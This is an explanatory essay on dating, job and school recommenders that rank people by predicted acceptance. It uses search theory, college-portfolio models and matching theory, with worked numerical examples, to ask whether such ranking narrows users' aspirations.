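# Recommenders that rank people by predicted acceptance, and their effect on whom and what users aspire to

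## How platforms come to rank people by predicted acceptance

A recommender system is software that chooses which few options a user sees first when there are too many to look through. Streaming services use recommenders for films and shops use them for products. Dating apps, job boards and school-choice tools use them for options that can turn the user down. A person can ignore a message, an employer can reject an application, and a school can give its places to other children. The designers of these systems therefore have a reason to estimate the chance that the other side would say yes if the user approached or applied, known as predicted acceptance, and to rank the likelier options higher.

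Ranking people by predicted acceptance can spare users wasted effort and some rejection, but it also affects whom they get to consider. If an app mostly shows users people who are likely to accept them, they may stop approaching anyone else and, in time, stop hoping for anyone else. Dating apps are the clearest case because both sides are individuals with their own tastes, and either can refuse.

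### Why recommending people differs from recommending films

Palomares, Porcel and colleagues (2020), in *Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, define a reciprocal recommender as a system that recommends people to people and succeeds only if both respond well. A film recommendation, by contrast, succeeds if the viewer likes the film. Twitter's suggestions of whom to follow don't meet the definition, because users can follow an account without its owner's consent. Most of the research has been on heterosexual dating and recruitment, where users fall into two distinct groups, with less on friend-finding and gay dating apps, where any user can in principle meet any other.

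The supply of people is also more limited. A million viewers can watch the same film, but a person has time for only so many dates and often leaves the app after finding a partner. When more people approach someone than that person can consider or accept, some of the approaches are wasted, which economists call congestion.

The two conditions for success often conflict. Kleinerman, Rosenfeld and colleagues, in *Supporting Users in Finding Successful Matches in Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, give the example of Alice, who is very interested in Bob. Bob is popular and has offers from many people who may suit him better. A recommender that considered only Alice's taste would show her Bob, and she would probably write to him and get no reply. If it considered only other people's interest in Alice, it would show her people who would gladly reply, including many she would never write to.

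### From a profile shown to a mutual like

A swipe-based app shows the user a candidate's profile, and the user likes it or passes. If the user likes it, the app can show the user's profile to the candidate, who also likes or passes. If both like each other's profiles, they match and can start a conversation, as ABC7's *Bumble kills swipe feature, introduces AI assistant for matchmaking* (2026) describes on Bumble. The person who likes first is the proposer, and the person who answers is the receiver.

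Three scores follow from this chain:

- *p*, the chance that the user likes the candidate when the app shows the profile;
- *q*, the chance that the candidate likes back once the user has sent a like, which is the predicted acceptance;
- *p* × *q*, the chance that showing the profile ends in a mutual like.

The multiplication is exact as long as *q* refers to candidates whom the user has liked, even if the two people's tastes are related. If a model instead estimates *q* from everyone who saw the user's profile, the product is only an approximation. The chance *q* also depends on more than attraction, because a candidate who never opens the app again cannot like anyone back.

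Suppose an app can show a user one of two candidates, X or Y. The user would like X with probability 0.6, and X would like the user back with probability 0.05. For Y, the figures are 0.3 and 0.4. Multiplying each pair gives the probability of a match, which is 0.03 for X and 0.12 for Y. An app that ranks by this product therefore shows Y, whom the user is half as likely to like. Over 100 such showings, X would receive about 60 likes and 3 matches, and Y about 30 likes and 12 matches. Even if the user were certain to like X, the product for X would rise only to 0.05, and Y would still rank first.

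Engineers can combine the two chances in other ways, and the choice matters:

| Scoring rule | X | Y | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's liking only (*p*) | 0.60 | 0.30 | X |
| Predicted acceptance only (*q*) | 0.05 | 0.40 | Y |
| Product | 0.03 | 0.12 | Y |
| Harmonic mean | 0.09 | 0.34 | Y |
| Simple average | 0.325 | 0.35 | Y |

The harmonic mean, 2*pq*/(*p* + *q*), is low whenever either chance is low, so it behaves much like the product. One low chance reduces the simple average much less, and Y ranks first by a small margin. An app that put about 54 per cent of the weight on the user's own liking and the rest on predicted acceptance would rank X first.

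None of these rules measures how much a match is worth to the user. The chance that someone taps "like" is only a rough sign of interest, and ranking by the product gives a match with X the same value as a match with Y. On these figures, X is the better use of the slot only if a match with X is worth more than four times as much as a match with Y, which an app that records only likes and passes can't measure directly.

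A system can also favour likely acceptances without estimating *q* separately. If engineers train a single model to predict matches or conversations, its output already accounts for every step leading to that outcome, including the candidate's acceptance. Candidates who rarely say yes to people like a given user will therefore score low for that user.

### Reciprocal recommenders since 2010

Research on such systems is recent. In 2010 Luiz Pizzato and colleagues presented RECON, an online dating recommender that scored both sides of a possible pair. According to Kleinerman and colleagues, RECON inferred what people wanted from the messages they had sent. In their example, Bob has written to ten women, of whom six never smoke, three smoke occasionally and one smokes regularly; four are slim, four are of average build and two are athletic. RECON treated such counts as his preferences and compared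 them with a woman's profile. It also compared her preferences with his profile, then ranked candidates by how well the two sides matched. It did better than baseline methods that used only the preferences of the person receiving the recommendations.

Peng Xia and colleagues later dropped the attributes and used only the pattern of messages. Their method counts two users as similar if they have written to many of the same people. It estimates Alice's interest in Bob by averaging her similarity to everyone who has already written to him, and estimates Bob's interest in Alice in the same way. The pair's score is the harmonic mean of the two results, or zero if either result is zero. Since the method uses averages, a large number of messages does not by itself raise Bob's score. Xia's team found that this method clearly outperformed RECON.

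Alfred Krzywicki and colleagues instead generated candidates from past interactions and then re-ranked them with a decision tree. They also pointed out the need to limit how often a recommender shows its most popular users. Predicted acceptance appears in job recommendation too, where Kleinerman and colleagues cite a recommender that includes an estimate of the chance that a company will reply to an application.

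Most of these systems gave the two sides equal weight. Kleinerman's team objected that some people write only to those likely to answer, while others follow their own taste and ignore the odds. The team therefore set the balance for each user based on that user's past behaviour. In a study with 398 participants, this method produced significantly more successful interactions than the leading alternatives, but users accepted fewer of its recommendations because they did not find some of the people shown attractive enough.

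Palomares and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers had given little attention to how to combine the two sides' preferences. This choice matters most for users' aspirations because it determines how unlikely acceptance must be before a platform stops showing a user someone they like a lot.

### What the companies say they optimise

Tinder, Hinge, Bumble and Meta all describe their dating recommenders in public, and none of the four descriptions includes a formula.

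Tinder once kept a single score for each user. Sean Rad, then the chief executive, said in 2016 that it measured "desirability", according to Engadget's *Tinder ditches its hidden desirability scores* (2019). The score borrowed from Elo ratings in chess, where beating a strong player earns more points than beating a weak one. On Tinder, a like from a high-scoring person raised a user's score more than a like from a low-scoring one. Engadget's writer presumed that users with higher scores were then shown more attractive profiles. Desirability in this sense means a person's standing in a market, judged by who approaches them, rather than their personal worth.

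Tinder now says it no longer relies on Elo. It gives most weight to activity, favouring people who use the app at the same time, and also considers distance, stated interests, likes and passes. Some of this amounts to predicting acceptance. To reach people likely to like a user, the company shows that user's profile to more people who have liked members with similar photos. It also adjusts the profiles a user sees according to how often other people like or pass on the user's own. Tinder therefore still collects the kind of data from which an Elo score could be computed. In the statement quoted in *Tinder explains how its algorithm works* (2019), the company added that it was still important to consider both parties' likes. In its current explanation, Tinder omits that remark and does not specify what outcome the ranking is meant to increase.

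Hinge is the most explicit about predicting interest on both sides. In 2018 it introduced a daily suggestion called Most Compatible, which, according to Engadget's *Hinge uses AI to suggest a 'most compatible' date every day* (2018), combined machine learning with the Gale-Shapley algorithm to find people whose interest would be mutual. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published the algorithm, also known as deferred acceptance, in 1962. Proposers work down their lists of preferences, and each receiver holds on to the best offer so far. In the pure procedure, a proposer loses nothing by trying a more preferred person first, because a refusal only moves the proposer one place down the list, whereas a refused user on a real app loses time and perhaps some pride.

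Hinge no longer mentions Gale-Shapley in its description. It says that a deep-learning system introduced in 2025 is better at identifying whom a user might like and "who's likely to like you too". According to Hinge, the system uses stated preferences, firm dealbreakers on either side, and past likes and matches, but the company does not publish their weights. In an interview reported in *Hinge’s CEO insists the app doesn’t have an ‘attractiveness score’* (Ventresca, 2024), Justin McLeod, Hinge's founder and its chief executive at the time, said that the app gives equal weight to whom users like and who likes them back. Equal weight could mean a product, which gives Y a fourfold lead in the worked example, or a simple average, which gives a near tie.

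McLeod's denial of an attractiveness score also rules out less than the users who complained might think. An app without a general rating of looks can still predict acceptance for each pair of users and withhold the people who would probably say no.

Hinge still shows users such people, but it limits how easily users can approach them. Its separate Standouts feed shows the profiles getting the most attention, and McLeod told Ventresca that the selection leans towards people the user is likely to like rather than people likely to like the user back. To approach a Standout, a user must send a Rose, a special like that goes to the top of the recipient's list. At the time, users got one free Rose a week and could buy three more for about $10. Disgruntled users called this "Rose Jail". McLeod defended the limit by saying that unlimited Roses would mean nothing, and said a Rose was twice as likely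 as an ordinary like to lead to a date.

Meta's *Facebook Dating AI system* (2025) explains that Meta ranks profiles by how likely the user is to like the profile or have a conversation with the person. It lists three main predictions: a like, time spent looking at the profile, and an exchange of messages. The first two depend only on the user, but an exchange of messages also requires the other person to reply. One of the signals Meta uses to predict an exchange is how often other people like, pass on or exchange messages with the same profile. Meta does not say how it weighs messages against likes, so an outsider cannot tell whether a profile the user is more likely to like would rank above one more likely to lead to a conversation. Users can compare the ranking with a "Not sorted" view, which shows profiles in random order.

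Bumble says only that its algorithms "predict your compatibility with others" using profile information, activity, photo verification and location, and it does not define compatibility. Users in the EU, the UK and California can request the personal data its recommender uses, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. That data would not show the formula Bumble uses to predict compatibility.

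The figures the companies report to investors are another clue to what they value. In *Tinder Transformation Advances, Hinge Grows Revenue 25% Year-Over-Year* (2025), Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, credited Hinge's new algorithm with a 15 per cent rise in matches and contact exchanges between March and August 2025. It told investors that its leading measures of how well Tinder works were Sparks, the number of users in a "six-way conversation" (apparently six messages back and forth rather than six people), and Spark coverage, the share of users who have at least one such conversation. Coverage rose 4 per cent in the year to December 2025, according to Match Group's *Tinder Sparks Coverage, a Core Engagement Metric for Conversations* (2026).

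Each of these outcomes requires two willing people, so a team trying to increase them has a reason to show Y instead of X. Coverage gives the team a separate incentive, because it rises when an overlooked user has a first conversation but not when a popular user has a tenth. But engineers may not train the ranking on the same measures used to judge the product's success, and Match Group has not said that they do.

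### Matchmakers that propose one person

In 2026 several companies began to replace the stream of profiles with a few chosen introductions. Bumble's founder, Whitney Wolfe Herd, told Axios it was "time for a new interaction model" (*Bumble plans a reset to lure Gen Z back*, 2026), and in May the company announced that it would phase out the swipe. By August it had also dropped its best-known rule, that women make the first move (Hinchliffe, *Bumble killed the feature that made it famous*, 2026). Bumble's AI assistant, Bee, was still in internal testing in March (The Next Web, 2026). Bee holds a private conversation with each user about values, goals and communication style. When it rates two people as compatible, it notifies both and summarises why they should suit each other.

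The start-up Known works similarly by voice. Marie Lansley, a San Francisco user interviewed for South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026), answered its questions for about 15 minutes and weeks later received one match with a written explanation. The man was not her type, and she was not keen to pay $15 for a meeting. Grindr's $120-a-month service, Edge, evaluates how compatible profiles are and recommends dates, according to Marketplace's *How dating apps hope to win users back* (2026).

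All three cases use the word "compatible", which could mean shared values, the likelihood that both people say yes, or some mixture. The ambiguity matters more here than on a swiping app, where a user who keeps swiping through a ranked feed will eventually get to X. If a matchmaker proposes one person at a time and ranks by the product, its user gets Y and may never learn that X was there.

### Three meanings of narrowed aspirations

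In the example, X is a reach option, someone the user values more than the usual candidates but who is less likely to accept the user. People who complain that apps narrow users' aspirations may mean any of three changes in how users relate to people like X.

- Narrower exposure: the app shows the user fewer of them.
- Narrower approaches: the user sends fewer of them a like or a message.
- A lower aspiration level: the user comes to hope for less, or accepts a lower minimum in a partner.

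The people a feed shows, the people a user approaches and the people the user wants can each change without the others. A Hinge user who sees few popular people in the main feed can still send their weekly Rose to one. Someone whose feed has not changed may approach fewer people who are unlikely to accept them, either because earlier messages went unanswered or because they learned how poor the odds are. A user can also stop approaching a certain type of person because they expect rejection, while still wanting that type as much as before.

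A company's logs record whom it showed to users and whom they liked, but likes are a poor measure of whom users want, because people choose whom to like partly by guessing who will respond. To find out whether users' desires have changed, researchers have to ask them what they want or observe whom they choose when nobody can reject them.

If a platform ranks people by the product and its estimates are at least somewhat accurate, narrower exposure is almost a mathematical consequence. The disputed claim is about what happens after exposure narrows, and it has three parts.

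The first is that users who see fewer reach options also pursue fewer, instead of finding them through search, paid features or another app. The second is that the market becomes congested, because a platform steers all its users at once and may send too many of them to the same people who are likely to accept. The ranking could also ease congestion, since it draws approaches away from the most popular users, who already receive more than they can answer.

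The third part, that ambitions shrink, is the most serious and the hardest to establish. It requires a change in what people want that persists without the feed. A user who now sends likes only to people like Y, but would still choose X if both were sure to say yes, has changed tactics but not ambitions.

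## Search theory: how high it pays one person to aim

An app that ranks by the product shows its user Y instead of X, whom the user likes more but who would seldom like the user back. Whether this leaves the user worse off depends on how much better X is, how burdensome an approach is and what alternatives the user has. Economists have studied the same decision about how high to aim in job searches and college applications, and their models give fairly definite answers for one person acting alone.

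### What one approach is worth

*A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) models a job seeker who comes across vacancies one at a time and either applies or moves on. Each vacancy has a utility *U*, which is how good the job would be for this person, and a chance *q* that an application succeeds (*p* in the paper). This *q* is the predicted acceptance from the dating example. Applying takes time and effort *k*, and a rejection adds disappointment *R*. A rejected applicant keeps searching, which has a value *V* because something good may still turn up.

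The expected surplus from applying is the chance of success times the gain over going on searching, less the costs:

*q*(*U* − *V*) − (1 − *q*)*R* − *k*

Applying pays when this is above zero, which happens when *U* exceeds

*U*\* = *V* + *k*/*q* + *R*(1 − *q*)/*q*

Economists call *U*\* the reservation utility. The two fractions have a simple meaning. At a chance of *q*, a person needs 1/*q* applications on average to get one success and goes through (1 − *q*)/*q* rejections on the way, so a success has to be good enough to pay for all of them. If searching is worth 2 and *k* and *R* are both 0.1, the minimum rises like this:

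| Chance of success | Applications per success | Rejections per success | Lowest utility worth applying for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 2.15 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 4 | 2.90 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 19 | 5.90 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 49 | 11.90 |

If applying takes no time or effort and rejection doesn't hurt, both fractions are zero and the minimum is *V* whatever the odds of acceptance. A like on a swiping app takes about a second, so a user who doesn't mind rejection should like anyone who would be better than continuing to search, even if that person is unlikely to like them back. A long, careful message takes much more effort, so the minimum for sending one rises as the odds of acceptance fall.

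The value of continuing to search also affects which option a person should try first. Suppose there are three options: A is worth 10 and accepts with probability 0.2, B is worth 3.5 and accepts with probability 0.65, and C is worth 3 and accepts with probability 0.8. Their expected values are 2, 2.275 and 2.4, so a person with no other prospects should try C first. Now suppose continuing to search is worth 2 and there are no costs. Success with A then improves on continuing to search by 8, while success with C improves on it by only 1. Multiplying each option's improvement by its probability of acceptance gives an expected surplus of 1.6 for A, 0.975 for B and 0.8 for C, which reverses the order. A comes first whenever continuing to search is worth more than about 0.67.

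### What a record of behaviour leaves out

A recommender has incomplete information about a person's tastes, so it can at best estimate the chance *p* that the person will apply for a given job. For a seeker whose reservation utility stays the same throughout, Bied and colleagues prove that the best ranking orders jobs by the product of the chance of success, the chance of applying, and the average amount by which the job exceeds that reservation utility when the person applies. The obvious simpler rankings each leave out at least one of these factors.

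Ranking by the chance of success alone puts C first, no matter how much the person values C. Ranking by utility alone puts A first, which is right in this example, but it would also put a job worth 11 ahead of A even if the employer accepted only one applicant in a thousand.

Ranking jobs by observed applications also fails, but less visibly. Suppose two jobs are each worth 5, and an applicant has a 0.1 chance of acceptance at the first and a 0.5 chance at the second. If applications are free, both jobs are worth applying for, so people will apply for them equally often. A model trained to predict applications would then score the two jobs the same, even though, if continuing to search is worth 2, the expected gain from applying is 0.3 for the first and 1.5 for the second.

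Ranking jobs by predicted hires comes closer to the best order. Predicted hires equal *p* × *q*, the same product that a dating app uses to predict matches, and leave out only the size of the gain. Bied and colleagues assume that the unobserved part of people's tastes follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one. The missing factor is then −ln(1 − *p*)/*p*. It is about 1.005 when people apply for 1 per cent of the jobs they see, 1.19 at 30 per cent, 1.53 at 60 per cent and 2.56 at 90 per cent. When applications are rare, the factor is close to 1 for every job, so ranking by predicted hires gives nearly the best order. This was the case in the French job-recommendation trials built on this model, where people applied for fewer than 1 per cent of the jobs recommended to them. Bied and colleagues found that using the wrong ranking target there caused a real but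 modest loss. They warn that the loss could be much larger where recommendations have a stronger effect on whether people apply.

Likes on a dating app are much more common than job applications. For X and Y, including the missing factor cuts Y's lead from fourfold to about threefold, so Y still ranks first. But this correction assumes that gains follow a bell curve, in which very large gains are rare, and we can't tell from a record of likes whether a match with X would bring such a gain.

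*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023) names this kind of difficulty. It arises when engineers want to know something about a person's mind, such as their preferences, but only have data on their behavior. The paper's example is an imaginary smart pantry that restocks itself by predicting what its owner will eat. The owner can't resist Doritos, so they have bought only small bags. The pantry starts ordering larger ones, the owner eats them, and the predictions prove correct. More data would improve the predictions without making the owner better off.

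An audit of Facebook found that its feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of another race, even though users said they valued those posts just as much. Facebook's suggestions of new friends, which users consider more carefully, did not show the same pattern, and in a laboratory experiment time pressure seemed to increase the bias. Swiping is also quick, so likes may be a worse guide to what users want than messages that take some thought to write.

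Unlike the pantry owner, who struggles with self-control, and Facebook's users, who were acting on habit, job seekers in the model of Bied and colleagues know their chances and apply exactly when the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks of applying. Their applications still don't reveal what a recommender needs to know, because a yes-or-no decision doesn't show how much the person stood to gain. Better judgement by users would therefore not close the gap between behaviour and welfare.

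### Why a second approach should aim higher

Most people on dating apps don't wait for one answer before sending the next like, and students usually apply to several colleges at once. *Simultaneous Search* (Chade and Smith, 2006) analyses this case. A person chooses a set of options, approaches them all and takes the best one that accepts. In the basic version the answers are independent, so a refusal from one option doesn't change the chance that another will accept.

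If the person in the example can make two approaches at no cost, the possible choices compare as follows:

| Approaches | Expected value | Chance that nobody accepts |
|---|---|---|
| C only | 2.400 | 0.20 |
| B and C | 3.115 | 0.07 |
| A and B | 3.820 | 0.28 |
| A and C | 3.920 | 0.16 |
| A, B and C | 4.492 | 0.056 |

Trying B and then C, the two options most likely to accept, has an expected value of 3.115. B accepts with probability 0.65, which contributes 2.275, and if B refuses, C accepts with probability 0.8, which contributes another 0.84. Trying A and then C has an expected value of 3.92, which is 26 per cent higher, even though A alone has the lowest expected value of the three. However, the risk of ending up with nobody rises from 7 to 16 per cent.

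This is because C already provides a fallback worth 2.4. Adding B gives a 0.65 chance of improving on that fallback by only 1.1, which is worth 0.715. Adding A gives a 0.2 chance of improving on it by 7.6, which is worth 1.52. The calculation is the same as for a job seeker's expected surplus, except that the fallback replaces the value of continuing to search.

A platform that scored each option separately would miss this. Ranking by predicted acceptance picks C and B, and so does ranking by expected value, even if the platform knows exactly what each option is worth to the user. Chade and Smith prove that a user who chooses the best set never aims lower than one who chooses the options with the highest individual expected values, and can aim higher. They also show that the best set can be found by starting with the best single option and repeatedly adding whichever one improves the set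 most. With 20 options this takes at most 210 evaluations, compared with more than a million possible sets, so a platform that knows how much its users value each option can easily do the calculation.

When a feed is full of similar people who are likely to accept, the user has more reason to include a reach option. After the user approaches C, a second person just like C adds 0.48 to the expected value and a third adds less than 0.1. A would still add at least 1.4, however many people like C the user had already approached.

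People who learn each answer before making the next approach should aim higher still. Martin Weitzman showed in 1979 that they should then approach people in order from the highest *U* − *k*/*q* to the lowest. By that rule, they should approach A first unless *k*, the burden of each attempt, is about 1.9 or more. A matchmaker that proposes one person at a time comes close to this case, but waiting weeks between introductions adds to that burden and favours the safer choice.

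All this assumes that the person wants only one success. Chade and Smith also consider someone who can enjoy every success in turn, best first, with later ones worth less. If the second success keeps more than about three-quarters of its value, B and C become the better pair. The argument for reach options is therefore stronger for a user looking for one long-term partner than for one happy with a series of dates.

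### When the answers are related

Treating each acceptance or refusal as independent is a strong assumption. If people broadly agree about who is attractive, or employers about who is qualified, one refusal makes the next more likely. In *The College Portfolio Problem* (Ali and Shorrer, 2021), every college judges an applicant by the same score, which the applicant doesn't know when applying, and admits anyone above its own cut-off.

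Their example has a top college worth 1 with a 22 per cent chance of admission, a middling one worth 0.45 with a 50 per cent chance, and a safe one worth 0.25 with an 87.5 per cent chance. A fourth college is both worse and harder to get into than the safe one, so it doesn't affect the choice. An applicant allowed one application should choose the middling college. With two, the applicant should choose the top and safe colleges instead.

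This happens for two reasons. The safe college matters only if the top one has refused the applicant, and a refusal suggests a low score, which hurts the applicant's chances at the middling college more than at the safe one. The safe college is also insurance, which makes gambling on the top one more attractive. Ali and Shorrer prove that applicants who can apply to more colleges should aim both higher and lower. Shorrer traced the idea to Ghana in an interview about the work, the American Economic Association's *Diversifying college applications* (2026). Students there apply to high schools before they sit a national exam, so a poor result can lead every school to refuse them.

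In Chade and Smith's version, by contrast, safety alone is no reason to choose an option. C is in the best pair because it has the highest expected value as well as the highest chance. If the answers in the worked example depended on one common score instead of being independent, the value of choosing B and C would fall to 2.725 and that of A and C only to 3.8, which strengthens the case for including A. Dating is probably somewhere between the two versions, since people's tastes overlap but aren't identical.

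### Rejection, scarcity and wrong estimates

In the model of Bied and colleagues, every rejection carries the same penalty, so approaching the people least likely to accept brings the largest expected penalty. In the worked example, though, only a large penalty changes which pair is best to approach. Approaching A and C brings one rejection on average, while approaching B and C brings 0.55. A and C remain the better pair until the penalty per rejection reaches about 1.8, or 60 per cent of the value of a match with C.

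Disappointment may also depend on how much a person had hoped for. Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling reputation-based behavioral biases in school choice*, suppose that students who apply to a school expect a share of its value *U* in proportion to their chance *q* of getting in. They feel admission as a gain over that expectation and rejection as a loss, and losses weigh more heavily than gains. The expected hurt is then proportional to *q*(1 − *q*)*U*. For schools of equal value, it is greatest when the odds are even and small when admission is unlikely, because the student never expected much.

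A student who cares only about where they end up should spread applications evenly. On a selectivity scale from 0 to 1, nine applications would go to schools at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. A student who fears disappointment concentrates on less selective schools and sends no more than a fixed number of applications above any given level of selectivity, however many they are allowed. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this student ends up at a worse school on average than an unbiased student with a large enough but limited number of applications. If the fear is mild, however, the student's most ambitious applications may go to schools that are too selective, because applying there raises little hope and so risks little disappointment.

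Users could therefore make few ambitious approaches even if an app gave them unlimited likes. Hiding the people likely to refuse would spare these users some pain, but it would also remove options that a less fearful person would try. Kleinberg and colleagues count the pain of rejection as a real part of the student's utility and separately measure how good a school the student attends. A platform would have to decide how much weight to give each.

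A limit on approaches works more simply. With one approach the best choice is C, and with two it is A and C. A charge of more than 1.52 per approach has a similar effect, since the person should then drop A and approach only C. Limits on likes or high costs of applying can therefore make people cautious without changing whom they want. Hinge's weekly Rose is a partial exception, since users send it on top of their ordinary likes, which can serve as the fallback.

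These calculations also assume that people know their chances. If A's true chance of accepting is 0.2, someone who believes it is 0.1 should still approach A and C, but someone who believes it is 0.05 will choose B and C and lose about a fifth of the achievable value. If the true chance is 0.05 and the person believes it is 0.2, they will choose A and C, which are worth 2.78, instead of B and C, which are worth 3.115. Accurate odds would help both people who choose wrongly, by leading the one who underestimates A's chance to aim higher and the one who overestimates it to aim lower.

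A platform can make the same mistakes on its users' behalf. If it underestimates A's chance and stops showing A, the user can't correct the error, and the platform gets no answers from A that would reveal it. A correct estimate may also become wrong if the platform sends many people to the same option. Bied and colleagues leave this out of their model.

### Setting a minimum

*Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (Landgren, Langendorf and Burgess, 2026) studies when to stop looking, rather than whom to approach. In its model, a searcher has a fixed number of periods and draws a random reward in each one until a reward meets a chosen threshold. The searcher then keeps that reward for the remaining periods. A higher threshold means a better reward but less time to enjoy it.

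Someone who accepts anything gets the average reward, and so does someone who always keeps drawing until time runs out. Landgren and colleagues prove that the best threshold lies above the average but is always finite. With two periods, it makes no sense to accept a first draw below the average, because a second draw yields the average in expectation. With 100 periods and normally distributed rewards, the best threshold is about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, which roughly one draw in 18 would meet. More time raises the best threshold. Search costs lower it, as would a dislike of losses.

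Aiming too high by a given amount lowers a searcher's payoff more than aiming too low by the same amount. This gives people who don't know what is available a reason to err on the low side. But searching also teaches them what is available, and earlier work by Meir Kohn and Steven Shavell showed that this can justify a higher threshold. Landgren and colleagues also simulated groups of 100 searchers who judged what was available from their peers' results. Those who looked only at peers doing better than themselves did much worse, because many kept searching for rewards they were unlikely to find.

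In this model, nobody can refuse the searcher. For dating, the average therefore has to be the average among people who would accept the user, rather than among everyone on the app. Landgren and colleagues suggest that a partner as desirable as oneself might be comparable to the average reward, a convenient assumption that they don't test. The model supports being somewhat choosy among attainable partners. It doesn't show how many people a user should approach who are unlikely to accept, and the portfolio argument is the better guide to that.

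A recommender can change the minimum a person should accept by changing their prospects. Bied and colleagues show that useful recommendations make job seekers choosier if they look ahead. The lowest utility they would accept from a job they were certain to get rises by exactly as much as the value of searching does. On this reasoning, a good recommender should lead its users to raise their minimum and turn down some options they would have accepted without it.

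The minimum can also change because of a mistaken belief. Bied and colleagues note that job seekers may misjudge which vacancies exist, and therefore what searching is worth. Similarly, a dating app user who mistook a feed of likely acceptances for the whole market could conclude that nobody like A was available and settle for C too soon. Better information would reverse that decision, because the user would still value A as much as before. These models all treat what people want as fixed, so they can explain a lower minimum but not a loss of desire.

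## Matching theory: what happens when everyone is steered at once

Search theory's case for including a reach option assumes that a person's chances don't depend on what other people do. But a platform advises everyone at once, and those chances change if enough users follow the advice. Matching theory, the branch of economics that studies who ends up with whom when both sides must agree, deals with this problem.

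### When aiming high is free

To see deferred acceptance, the Gale-Shapley procedure, at work, take three men and three women with these preferences:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | Gia | Hana | Iris |
| Eli | Gia | Iris | Hana |
| Finn | Hana | Gia | Iris |
| Gia | Finn | Eli | Dan |
| Hana | Dan | Finn | Eli |
| Iris | Dan | Eli | Finn |

Each man first proposes to his favourite woman. Dan and Eli both propose to Gia, who holds on to Eli and refuses Dan. Finn proposes to Hana, who holds on to him. Dan then proposes to Hana, the next woman on his list, and she prefers him and lets Finn go. Finn then proposes to Gia, who prefers him to Eli, and Eli goes on to Iris. Everyone now has a partner, so the procedure stops. The final pairs are Finn and Gia, Dan and Hana, and Eli and Iris. This matching is stable, meaning that no man and woman would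 both prefer each other to their partners.

If Dan had guessed that Gia would refuse him and started with Hana, he would still have ended up with Hana. She had accepted Finn only provisionally, so asking her later did Dan no harm. But if Gia had liked Dan best, he would have missed out on her by starting with Hana. Lester Dubins and David Freedman in 1981, and Alvin Roth in 1982, proved that no proposer can do better than to follow his true order of preference. This holds only if his list can be as long as he likes, and it doesn't apply to receivers, who can sometimes gain by refusing someone they find acceptable.

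### Ten men and one woman

Dating apps have no clearing house that collects everyone's preferences before anybody commits. If Dan writes to Gia first and waits a week for an answer, Hana may have started seeing Finn by then. Each attempt also takes up both Dan's and Gia's time and attention. An app that puts Hana at the top of Dan's feed can therefore help him, provided it isn't sending everyone else to Hana too.

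Suppose an app shows ten men the same woman, and she would say yes to each with probability 0.5. The predictions add up to five dates. If she can go on only one, the expected number is just under one, and each man's chance is about 0.1 on average instead of 0.5. The "effective dates" measure in one dating-app trial is meant to capture this gap. If the app instead shows each man a different woman, who would say yes with probability 0.3, the expected number of dates is three, even though each prediction is lower.

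The best plan is to send one man to the popular woman and the other nine to different women, which gives an expected 3.2 dates. A second man sent to her would help only if she refused the first, so he would add 0.25 of a date, less than the 0.3 he would add elsewhere. Each prediction of 0.5 was correct for a man approaching her alone, so the mistake was to act on all ten predictions at once. Schools can fill up in the same way if every family acts on the same published odds, which researchers have simulated for New York.

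### Applications that nobody reads

Crowding also arises without a recommender. *Managing Congestion in Matching Markets* (Arnosti, Johari and Kanoria, 2021) models a large market in which each applicant applies to several employers at once. Each employer later screens its applicants one at a time for suitability, at a cost, but can't tell who has already taken another job. All jobs look alike in advance, and applicants accept the first offer they get.

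When applying is easy and there are plenty of employers, most of the applicants an employer picks have already accepted other jobs. Checking them uses up the whole benefit of hiring, and some employers stop looking at applications. When there are too few employers, the applicants suffer instead, because they compete by sending more applications, many of which nobody reads. With 14 applicants for every 10 employers, this competition uses up at least half the value of the jobs they get. Making it easier to apply doesn't help, because people respond by sending more applications.

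Limiting the number of applications can recover much of the loss. Where employers had been giving up, Arnosti and colleagues prove that some limit makes both sides better off. In all the cases they computed, a single limit gave each side at least three-quarters of what it would get under its own best limit. Charging for applications helps employers just as much but leaves applicants worse off. Wasted approaches can also drive people out of the market. In a study of Airbnb by Fradkin, which the paper cites, only 15 per cent of enquiries led to a booking, and an initial rejection halved the chance that the guest booked anywhere.

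All jobs look alike in this model, so a limit never forces anyone to choose between a safe option and a reach option. When options differ, as in the portfolio example from search theory, a limit on likes could reduce crowding but also make users more cautious.

### Showing everyone fewer people

A platform can also restrict what people see. *Competing by Restricting Choice* (Halaburda, Piskorski and Yıldırım, 2017) models a market where everyone meets *N* people from the other side and can make one offer, and two people match only if they choose each other. Tastes are entirely personal, so nobody is popular in advance. The recipient of an offer is equally likely to have chosen any of the *N* people they met or nobody, so an offer has a 1/(*N* + 1) chance of being mutual.

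A larger *N* gives people a better favourite but a lower chance that the favourite chooses them. Which effect is stronger depends on how content they are to stay single. If the value of each partner and the value of being alone both range evenly from 0 to 1, the average gain over staying single is:

| People shown to each user | Being alone is worth 0 | Being alone is worth 0.5 | Being alone is worth 0.8 |
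|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.0100 |
| 2 | 0.222 | 0.069 | 0.0124 |
| 4 | 0.160 | 0.061 | 0.0131 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.037 | 0.0106 |

Someone who would hate to stay single does best when everyone sees only one person, while someone who is happy alone prefers that everyone sees about four. Halaburda and colleagues use this to explain how eHarmony, which limited the people its customers could see and contact, could charge on average 25 per cent more than Match.com, which set no such limit. The restriction has to apply to both sides because the benefit comes from the other person having fewer alternatives.

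The platform in this model does not predict who suits whom. The matchmaking services of 2026 that propose one person at a time could therefore raise the share of introductions that succeed even if their compatibility scores were worthless. A rise in matches after a company narrows the choice isn't evidence that it now predicts compatibility better.

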